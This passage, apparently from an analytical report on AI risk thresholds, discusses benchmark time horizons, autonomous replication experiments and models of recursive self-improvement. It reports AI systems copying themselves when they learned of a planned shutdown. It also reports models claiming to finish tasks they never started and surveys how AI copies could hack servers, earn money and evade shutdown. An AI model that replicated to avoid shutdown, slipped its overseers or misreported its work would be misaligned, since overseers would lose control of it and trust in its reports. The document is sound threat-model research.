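A test also can't distinguish between models at the bottom of its range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, note that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score zero. They combine many tests into one scale, like measuring a long wall with several short, overlapping rulers. This index can track progress for longer than any single test, but its points have no meaning outside the index. A government that wanted to use it for a threshold would have to work out separately what a model with a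 given number of points can do.

A high score on a single try also doesn't show whether a model is reliable. Suppose a model answers 95 percent of a set of easy questions correctly, and testers then ask each question five times in slightly altered versions. If the model always fails on the same questions, it will still answer 95 percent of the set correctly all five times. If its errors fall at random, it will do so for only 77 percent.

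A system's best performance and its reliability matter for different dangers. A criminal who can check the results and try again needs only one success, so the relevant measure is the system's best performance. Reliability matters more when a system acts for days without help. If a plan has 20 steps and each one works 97 percent of the time, the whole plan works only 54 percent of the time.

METR responded to saturation by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Models continued to improve exponentially on tasks that a program can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They did worse on tasks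 where success was a matter of judgement. In one, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of METR-style time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI in their own research. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the estimates from the models' scores on other tests, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but even a much smaller gap would matter to anyone who set a threshold in hours.

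### How many hours are dangerous?

Training compute meets most of the four conditions for a useful warning. Developers can measure it, see how far below a limit they are, and know the total before the model exists. The time horizon does less well, because METR can measure it only after training and only up to the length of its longest tasks. However, it is closer to what people worry about, since it measures what a model can do.

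No theory links training compute or task length to harm, and no calculation like the Lawson criterion gives a dangerous number of FLOP or hours. The best available substitute is to pick one particular harm and estimate how long a skilled person would take to cause it. If experts estimated that breaking into a certain kind of company network took 40 hours, there would at least be a reason to set a threshold at a 40-hour time horizon.

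Even this would require measuring each kind of work separately. METR (2026), in a note on the method's limits, reports that time horizons for mathematics are fairly close to those for software, but are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. The gap can be larger still in the physical world. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly two hours for software in METR's original measurements, but about two minutes for making coffee.

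Even under the generous assumptions that the software figures apply to the 40-hour break-in and that time horizons keep doubling every 131 days, a company that needed six months to prepare its safeguards couldn't have told from Mythos Preview's reading whether it still had time. From that reading of 16 hours, models would reach 40 hours in a little under six months. From the lower end of the confidence interval, 8.5 hours, they would take nearly ten months. If the true figure were at the upper end, 55 hours, Mythos Preview would already have crossed the threshold.

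## Autonomous replication as a threshold

Autonomous replication means that an AI system obtains computers and runs working copies of itself without human help. No theory connects training compute or task length to harm, but at least a partial theory connects replication to it. If each copy starts more than one successor on average, the number of copies grows by itself, as infections do when the reproduction number R is above 1. Most headlines about self-replicating AI concern something much easier than crossing this dynamical threshold.

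### The original proposal

In 2023 a researcher at METR, then known as ARC Evals, sketched a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation". The test begins with an AI system in a data centre that nobody monitors. The system has an internet connection, some money and its own weights, the file of numerical settings that makes up a trained model. It crosses the threshold if it can do all of this unaided:

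- earn more than it spends on computing, through freelance work or crime
- use the money to obtain more computing power
- install itself there and fix whatever goes wrong
- adapt to the changes that a year might bring, such as stricter checks at a few big banks
- plausibly survive attempts to shut it down, by hiding well or by using many different sources of computing

The researcher admitted that this threshold "lacks legibility and reproducibility". Two careful teams might well disagree about whether the same system had crossed it. No laboratory can let a system commit real fraud, or find out whether the police would catch it. Under the proposal, evaluators therefore assume the system would succeed at such steps, and judge only whether it can go from one copy to a few.

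The researcher suggested fixed tasks at two levels as a more practical substitute. Almost any system that could replicate would manage the easier tasks, such as opening an email account or installing a small model on a rented computer. Failing them is therefore good evidence that a system can't replicate, but passing them proves little. The harder tasks include building a booking website that a freelancer might charge $2,000 for. A developer could promise that none of its models would pass, say, half of the harder tasks.

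### Four stages

People use "self-replication" for at least four different things:

| Stage | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Copying files | Access to the weights and somewhere to put them |
| Running a working copy | A computer with suitable chips, and the skill to install the software |
| Sustaining a growing population | Enough money or stolen computing to start new copies faster than people shut down old ones |
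| Needing no humans at all | Control of power stations, mines, chip factories and the robots to run them |

One model in the experiments below takes up 119 gigabytes, about as much as a large video game, and any computer can easily copy a file of that size. But the copy does nothing until a suitable machine runs it, and it keeps running only until somebody notices it and shuts it down or the rent for the machine goes unpaid.

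Ajeya Cotra described the last stage in January 2026 in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about the future of AI. Cotra wanted a clearer milestone than AGI and proposed a "completely self-sufficient AI population". If every human suddenly died, such a population could keep copying itself indefinitely. It would have to repair its own power supply, mine quartz and make it into chips, and find new materials as old ones ran out. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

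This milestone depends on how widely people use AI as well as on what AI can do. A system that could run a power station doesn't count if people still run them all. Cotra sees this as an advantage because she expects companies to automate the whole AI supply chain as soon as they can.

AI self-sufficiency would make a poor warning, as Cotra acknowledges, because AI systems might take control while they still relied on people for physical work. She also expects an ambiguous period when a few people still work in the supply chain and nobody is sure whether AI systems could replace them. It is therefore more useful to watch for the earlier stage, when a growing population of AI systems still depends on power stations and chip factories run by people.

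### When the number of copies grows

Suppose that copies rent their computers and pool what they earn. The reproduction number is then

R = daily profit per copy × average days before shutdown / cost of starting a new copy

One model that replicated in the experiments below runs on a processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. At $1.50 an hour, a copy costs $36 a day to run. If each copy earns $45 a day and starting a new one costs $180, a copy makes a profit of $9 a day and has to last 20 days on average to pay for its replacement.

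| Average days before shutdown | R | New copies per day | Copies lost per day | 100 copies after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.8 | 5% | 6.25% | About 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 5% | 5% | 100 |
| 25 | 1.25 | 5% | 4% | About 3,800 |

The three rows describe the same AI system and differ only in how long cloud companies, banks and the police take to find a copy. R therefore depends on the system's surroundings as well as the model, so nobody can measure it by testing the model alone. It would rise if processors became cheaper and fall if fraud checks improved. It would probably also fall as the number of copies grew, because thousands of copies would be easier to notice than ten and would compete with each other for the same work.

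### Running a copy on a supplied machine

Researchers have tested the second stage, running a working copy, more directly than the others. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a team from Fudan University in Shanghai told 32 AI systems to replicate themselves on a second virtual machine. The team supplied the login details but left out some of the necessary software, so each system had to work out what was missing. A trial counted as a success if the copy ran separately from the original and answered a greeting. Each system had ten trials, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once.

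The success rate rose from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 percent for one with 123 billion. Size predicted success only roughly, since Qwen2.5-32B also reached 70 percent with about a quarter as many parameters. The rates are also imprecise, because seven successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate between about 40 and 90 percent.

Pan and colleagues saw replication only in models that scored above 39 on LiveBench, a general test of language models. That score would be a convenient threshold because anyone can look it up, but some of the weaker models may have been able to replicate occasionally. Each model had only ten trials, and one that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of failing all of them.

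### Breaking in first

The Fudan systems had permission to use the second machine, but in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) made their systems break into one. The team, at the research group Palisade, gave each system a single instruction. The system had to get into a server, install a copy of a model and the software for operating a computer, and get the copy to answer queries. The servers were deliberately easy targets, each with one common type of flaw and no defences, and the instruction named the server to attack.

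Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, or 33 percent. The larger but older Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of 47, or 19 percent. These figures exclude refusals. The larger model refused in another 77 runs, so its success rate over all runs was only 7 percent. Excluding refusals still makes sense in a test of ability, because the researchers could often avoid them by describing the task differently.

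The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 install Qwen3.5-122B rather than copy themselves, because the two models' weights stay on their companies' servers. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 33 percent. Installing another model takes much of the same skill as self-replication.

The rates for individual steps are more informative than the final ones. For Anthropic's models, leaving out refusals, they were:

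| Step completed | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took control of the server | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Copied the weights | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Started the model | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Copy answered queries | 6% | 16% | 81% |

Someone tracking only the bottom row would have seen slow progress and then a fivefold jump in three months. The rows above it show that Opus 4.5 could already do nearly everything except get the copy to answer. NIF's gain was similarly misleading before August 2021. Palisade published these figures in May 2026, too late to warn of the jump, but testers could collect the same figures for each new model.

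Palisade also tested whether the copies could make further copies. When Qwen3.5-122B's successful copies attacked a second server, 9 percent of runs succeeded, and 6 percent succeeded at a third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others in 2 hours 41 minutes without further instructions. The four machines were on three continents. But each copy had only one server to attack, so R could not exceed 1, no matter how skilled the model was.

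For a copy that steals its computing power, R is the number of suitable servers it finds before someone removes it, multiplied by its success rate. At a 6 percent success rate it would have to find about 17 servers to replace itself, and at 33 percent about three. Palisade did not test how many suitable servers a copy could find. Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main bottleneck, because few servers on the open internet have suitable processors and a copy would also need to be able to break into those that do. Real servers usually have defences, which would lower the success rate.

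Time is less of an obstacle. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, and the researchers cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder.

Outside experts were fairly calm about these results. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security specialists said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, was more worried about criminals using AI to speed up ordinary attacks. Air and colleagues point out that large transfers are routine wherever people run AI models. Those places also have suitable processors, so the size of the files may protect them less than it would an ordinary office. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, another expert knew of no malware outside a laboratory that had copied itself along with a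 language model.

### Smaller models on household devices

A small model wouldn't need to move hundreds of gigabytes or find a powerful server to replicate. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied whether AI could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. They found that a 9-billion-parameter model could get a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried.

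Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of self-replication but made mistakes when stringing them together. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to do the same by the end of 2026. They think a population of self-replicating models might take days to double and would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. At four days per doubling, one copy would become about a thousand in 40 days.

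Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reported that the tests left out some security steps. Critics also objected that the controlling model ran elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). If so, the model that spread was not the one in control, and no model had replicated itself. This criticism is fair to the experiments but weaker against the forecast that small models will soon be able to do the controlling model's job.

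### A red line or no credible threat

In March 2025 the Fudan team announced that AI systems could already replicate themselves, a capability that many statements on AI safety treat as a red line. A month later the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found no credible threat of self-replication. AISI's *RepliBench* tests whether an AI system can obtain a model's weights, get money or computing power, install the model, and keep it running outside human control. The Fudan team had mainly tested whether a system could install the model.

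| | Pan and colleagues | UK AISI | Air and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the weights | Supplied | Tested | Supplied |
| Getting a computer | Login details supplied | Tested, partly in simulation | Tested on easy targets |
| Running a working copy | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Earning money | Not tested | Tested in simulation | Not tested |
| Staying in operation | Tested in a side experiment | Tested | Not tested |

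The abstract of *RepliBench* reports results for five models on 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 families, and on 9 in their hardest versions. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeded in only 7 percent of independent attempts would score above 50 percent.

Even so, every model failed the identity check, which required a convincing photograph of a person and a matching identity card. Models also had trouble setting up copies that would keep running and obtaining realistically protected weights. They were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money.

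UK AISI tested the abilities separately. It cautioned that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate in the real world, but one that can might still fail to combine them. The Fudan definition is much less demanding, because it covers only replication on a machine that the AI system "has access to". Both teams were right about the stage they tested, but a law that required action once AI could "self-replicate" would have applied in March 2025 under the Fudan definition and not under UK AISI's.

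Differences in testing may also explain some of the disagreement. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models than Pan and colleagues at Fudan and found little risk, but Pan and colleagues suspected that the companies hadn't drawn out everything their models could do. The institute noticed a related problem in its own tests, where some models reported finishing tasks they had never started and others refused once they recognized that the environment was simulated. This makes it hard to know how much of a low score reflects unwillingness rather than inability.

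### The steps after a working copy

METR uses the term "rogue replication" for AI systems that can acquire and maintain the resources they need and evade shutdown, independently of people. In its late-2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that OpenAI's models were very unlikely to manage this within six months if progress stayed on trend. Its main reason was that AI agents do better on tests than in messier real situations. They could solve hard programming problems that take people an hour, yet they made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. Fraud investigators and the police would also work against a rogue copy.

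This argument is strong because survival depends on reliability. In the rental example, a copy has to last 20 days to replace itself, so its chance of making a fatal mistake or getting caught can't average more than 5 percent a day. A model that can do every step once, or once in ten tries, may be far less reliable than that.

The six months have passed, however, and progress was faster than METR's cautious projection allowed. METR calculated that OpenAI's models would reach a time horizon of at most about 13 hours by April 2026, and thought that even 20 hours would be too short for rogue replication. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a measured time horizon of at least 16 hours that spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but not make them highly robust, and it expected such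 operations to become more robust.

METR's argument is weaker when people help the AI system. A criminal can pass an identity check, open a bank account and choose targets, which removes several of the obstacles that stopped the models in *RepliBench*. With human help, a population of copies can also persist when R is below 1. If R is 0.8, each copy that someone releases leads to five copies in total before the line dies out, by the same formula as for imported infections. If each copy lasts 16 days, a gang that released one a day would keep about 80 running. None of these copies would count toward a threshold that requires the AI system to act without help.

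Whether AI systems would try to replicate on their own is a separate question from whether they can. The Fudan team ran trials in which a system, while working on something else, discovered that people planned to shut it down. In some trials, the system copied itself without being told to. But Air and colleagues note that the UK institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though measured ability rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. For now, people who deliberately release such systems seem the more likely source of trouble.

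### Replication in company policies

AI companies used to treat replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's first safety policy listed it among the abilities that would require the company's third level of safeguards, ASL-3. The October 2024 version downgraded it to a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and the 2026 version removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds, as Air and colleagues recount. In 2025, OpenAI also moved it from the abilities it tracks to those it only researches, so replication no longer holds up a release.

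These changes are defensible. Installing a copy in a laboratory falls far short of sustaining a population of copies, and a company required to act on the Fudan result would have been responding to little evidence of danger. But the companies were removing the threshold while models were quickly getting better at replicating themselves. Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of Palisade's runs, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81 percent.

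Other thresholds may catch some of the same models. Both companies also test for hacking ability, which a copy needs if it steals its computing power. But a copy that rented computing power with money from freelance work could stay below a hacking threshold indefinitely.

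## When self-improvement would sustain itself

A growing population of identical AI copies could be dangerous, but the copies would not improve. With recursive self-improvement, AI systems would help build better successors. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

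*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that progress could slow down even with AI doing all the research, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The closest counterpart to fusion's ignition is therefore the point where AI's contribution to AI research more than offsets the rising difficulty of further progress. Beyond that point, progress would speed up even without additional computers or researchers.

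### Jones's equation

Most models of this process start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general:

growth in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The sign ^ means "to the power of". A is the level of technology, which for AI usually means software efficiency. If A doubles, developers get the same results with half the computation. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their productivity.

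The exponent λ (lambda) measures crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.7, they make progress only about 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29 percent. A team of fixed size keeps making progress, but more and more slowly. To hold the growth rate steady, the team would have to become about 64 percent larger with each doubling of A.

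Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers, C. More efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, so L = C × A, and the equation becomes

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as A grows if λ is larger than β, and falls if β is larger. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 15 percent, so progress is faster than exponential. If β is 0.9 instead, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13 percent. Growth is exactly exponential when the two exponents are equal. Extra computers would speed up progress immediately, but they wouldn't change which exponent is larger.

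When λ exceeds β, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times add up to a finite total. In the equation, A therefore becomes infinite on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Some factor the equation leaves out would limit the growth first, just as a rabbit population grows exponentially only until it runs out of grass.

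Ord also points out that this version isn't really a model of an intelligence explosion. The AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer, so "labour explosion" would be a better name.

### Different meanings of r

Papers on this subject often summarise the result in a number called r, with a critical value of 1, but they define r differently. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as λ/β. Ord uses 1 + λ − β, the exponent of A. With a λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.5, r is 1.4 by the first definition and 1.2 by the second. Both definitions give 1 when λ equals β, so both show whether progress accelerates, but interpreting any other value requires knowing which formula produced it. Below, r means λ/β.

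The ratio r doesn't determine how quickly progress would accelerate. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, averaged from estimates for three areas of AI research, and assume that efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76 percent as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half. If both exponents were half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

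A λ of 1.40 is also odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which is the opposite of crowding, and most versions of Jones's model don't allow λ to exceed 1. The year-and-a-half figure therefore deserves less confidence than the finding that r may exceed 1.

### A reproduction number for AI research

At present people and AI systems do the research together, and many AI-generated improvements never make it into the next model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, allows for this with a reproduction number:

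R = transmitted share × gain / hardening of the frontier

AI becomes 1 percent better at research when it can do a fixed set of research tasks at 1 percent lower cost. If that improvement could make later research 3 percent more productive, the gain is 3. The transmitted share is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the AI's successor after testing, training and deployment. The hardening of the frontier is the loss from using up the easier ideas. If the same 1 percent improvement makes further improvements 2 percent harder to get, the hardening is 2.

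One of Burtsev's scenarios starts with half the benefit getting through:

R = 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75

Suppose the company then clears a backlog in its testing department, and the transmitted share rises to 0.8:

R = 0.8 × 3 / 2 = 1.2

The company has crossed the boundary without changing its AI model or its research problems. Self-improvement doesn't have to become self-sustaining at any particular level of intelligence, so a test of the model alone can't detect the crossing. A high transmitted share also doesn't require people to leave the process. A company whose staff check AI's ideas quickly and well could have a higher share than one with a fully autonomous system whose results keep failing evaluation.

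To see what R means, suppose that a lucky discovery puts a laboratory slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If R is below 1, the lead shrinks, and if R is above 1, it grows. The speed depends on how long an improvement takes to come back as better research. With an R of 1.2 and a half-year cycle, the lead can grow by no more than

ln(1.2) / 0.5 ≈ 0.36 a year

This is the same as multiplying it by 1.2 twice a year, or 44 percent annual growth.

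Burtsev's R equals the r from Jones's equation if AI does all the research and every improvement gets through. In that case, the gain equals λ and the hardening equals β, so R = λ/β.

### Crossing the boundary without noticing

The figure of 0.36 is an upper limit, which applies when research is very fast compared with the length of the cycle. At the research pace Burtsev assumes for 2026, the formulas give a lead that grows by only about 1.6 percent a year, or about 12 percent at ten times that pace. Burtsev chose the starting pace to match surveys that expected AGI around 2050, so it is probably too slow. But even at the faster pace, nobody could pick out the crossing on a chart of AI progress, and a laboratory could be past the boundary for some time before progress visibly accelerated.

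Progress can also be fast when R is below 1, so rapid progress doesn't prove that self-improvement sustains itself. More money and computers speed up research without necessarily changing R. Feedback also helps. If R is constant and below 1, a lasting increase in research effort eventually produces 1/(1 − R) times as many doublings in AI as it would without feedback, by the same formula as for imported infections. That is twice as many at an R of 0.5 and four times as many at 0.75.

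Burtsev's simulations show both effects. They place AGI halfway to the limit of current research methods and superintelligence 80 percent of the way there:

| Gain | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The dates aren't forecasts, since Burtsev picked the gains to illustrate different kinds of behaviour. In the row with a gain of 3, R exceeds 1 only slightly, and only between about 11 and 30 percent of the way to the limit. It drops below 1 long before AGI arrives, yet AGI still comes 11 years earlier than it would without feedback.

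R falls again because progress gets harder at a steeply increasing rate as researchers exhaust the current methods. Self-amplification can therefore be intense but temporary, like the burn at NIF. A new method would extend the limit and could restart self-amplification.

### Several laboratories together

Laboratories learn from each other's papers, products and former employees. Suppose there are three similar laboratories, and each improvement leads to an average of 0.6 further improvements in the laboratory that made it and 0.3 in each of the other two. Each laboratory has an R of 0.6 by itself, but each improvement produces 1.2 new ones in total, so the three together are past the boundary.

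Burtsev simulated an open research community of this kind, in which no laboratory would cross the boundary alone. The community went from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. A group of secretive laboratories took 6.1 years, although they put in 25 percent more research effort and the leading laboratory was exactly at the boundary by itself.

The growth is therefore visible only in the total, so someone who monitored each company separately would miss a crossing of this kind. This is the reverse of the epidemic example with two regions, where the average hid the growing outbreak.

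### Hardware and the economy

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the idea beyond AI laboratories. Progress in one field of research, such as software, helps others, such as chip design. Better technology also raises economic output, which pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. As with the three laboratories, no loop has to be strong enough by itself.

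If AI does all software research and 5 percent of the research in other fields, the paper's simple simulation, based on recent trends, produces a singularity within six years. According to the paper, tasks AI can't yet do don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

However, feedback loops that depend on manufacturing hardware are slow. A company can use better software in its own research almost immediately, but Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually require years of construction and manufacturing. Most estimates therefore cover software alone, with the number of computers held fixed.

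### The time per cycle

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, as if better software helped to improve itself from one instant to the next. But someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. Ord shows that the length of this cycle matters more to a singularity than the size of the improvements.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the simplest case in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed after two years, and that AI systems running on them do all the design work. The AI systems then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, but only because the cycle shrinks towards zero. If every cycle took at least a week, only a finite number would fit before any given date, and capability would stay finite however much each one added.

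Even if each cycle of self-improvement is shorter than the last, the cycles may not shrink fast enough to produce a singularity. If they last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit and there is no singularity. If they last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total never exceeds two years. Ord proves that a singularity requires both infinitely many cycles in a finite time and improvements that add up to more than any limit, so even enormous improvements in each cycle can't make up for cycles that take too long.

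Ord thinks cycle times will almost certainly reach a minimum, and describes an explosion in four phases:

1. AI improves exponentially at the speed of human research.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the cycle, so growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. The cycle can't get any shorter, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
4. AI approaches some limit and progress levels off.

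A minimum cycle time would also change Chan and colleagues' example. By the ninth doubling, efficiency would be doubling about every 16 days. They report that training runs can take three months or more. If each cycle needed a new three-month run, each run would have to improve efficiency more than fiftyfold to keep that pace. Developers might avoid this by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much improvement that can produce.

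None of this makes self-improvement safe. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would take a year. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their cycle times, which would be much easier to measure than most quantities in these models.

### Estimates of the parameters

Burtsev knows of no direct estimates of the gain, the transmitted share or the hardening. Other researchers have estimated combinations of these quantities from the history of AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects several estimates of r, the number of times that efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort:

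| Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, another study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Running AI models (Tadepalli's own estimate) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, but that estimate uses data from years when developers were also using far more computing. Some software improvements work well only in very large models, so they might have achieved little without the extra computing. Chan and colleagues warn that r could be lower once the supply of computing stops growing so fast. They say it could also be higher, partly because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

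Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, thinks a single r can't settle the question. Jones's equation implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace any excellent one. By this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides progress into efficiency (how much research a given computer can do on tasks AI has mastered) and capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all).

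Capability and efficiency both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks almost instantly, but people still have to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks. Fusion ignition also has two separate requirements.

Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07 by comparing how fast efficiency has been doubling (about every 9 months) with how fast research staff has (about every 9.7 months). The estimate of the return on capability is based on METR's time horizons and on how long the tasks in METR's tests take people. On Tadepalli's assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people. This gives a return on capability of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

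Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of the uncertain inputs. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of them. That figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, so it isn't the probability of an explosion, but it does show that the evidence can't settle whether one would occur. Efficiency had the weaker return in 80 percent of the draws. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85 percent of the draws in the fastest fifth.

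Cunningham and colleagues ask whether self-improvement already sustains itself. They multiply three numbers: how much efficiency responds to research effort, how much research effort responds to AI capability, and how much capability responds to efficiency. If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling research effort doubles efficiency. For self-improvement to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, which requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. From engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, they calculate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since early 2025, which corresponds to an R of a little under 0.6.

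The engineers probably overestimated, which would make the true R lower. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each point appears to be increasing, so the latest value could be higher. The paper concludes that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining, but doesn't rule out that it soon will be. Tadepalli's result is compatible with this conclusion because it concerns what would happen as AI takes over more of the research at recent rates.

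### Comparison with the Lawson criterion

Both ignition and self-sustaining AI research are dynamical thresholds at which a gain that feeds on itself overtakes a loss. Most of the terms have a counterpart:

| Fusion | AI research | What researchers know about the AI term |
|---|---|---|
| Heating by alpha particles | Gain in research productivity from better AI | Rough estimates, mostly from surveys |
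| Share of alpha particles' energy that stays in the plasma | Share of the benefit that reaches the next AI system | No direct estimates |
| Losses by radiation and conduction | Hardening of the frontier | Only estimates combined with other terms |
| External heaters | Human researchers and additional computers | Good figures inside companies, estimates outside |
| Temperature | Capability | No agreed scale |

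The cycle time is more like the time between one infection and the next than like the confinement time in fusion. A longer cycle slows any growth or decline but leaves R unchanged, whereas a longer confinement time makes ignition easier.

The AI condition is much less useful for prediction because nobody can yet measure its terms separately. Physicists can measure how readily nuclei fuse by firing a beam of particles at a target, without a plasma near ignition. They can then calculate what a plasma needs to ignite at each temperature. AI researchers mostly have to infer the gain and the hardening from the same record of past progress, in which software, computing and staff grew together.

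The AI threshold can also move. Deuterium and tritium fuse in the same way in every machine, but a new training method can suddenly change the gain and the hardening. Fermi could extrapolate to the critical size of the Chicago pile because each new layer resembled the ones below it. An AI researcher who had watched R rise from 0.4 to 0.6 would have no such basis for predicting the next step. More generally, Ord argues that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. An R above 1 is still evidence, though not proof, that an explosion is under way.

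### Objections and replies

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a software-only explosion assumes that the supply is fixed. Chan and colleagues accept that this limit could prevent such an explosion. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible. More efficient software wouldn't help, because it would reduce the computing needed for experiments and for training runs by the same factor. The counterargument is that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and better methods might let them do this more often. Nobody has enough data to say how far small experiments can replace large ones.

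**Research can't be split up without limit.** In Jones's equation, a company can reach any speed of progress by adding enough researchers. Trammell (2026) objects in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, try them out and learn from the results, and some of these steps must wait for others. A million AI researchers would face the same problem, and would also have to avoid repeating each other's work.

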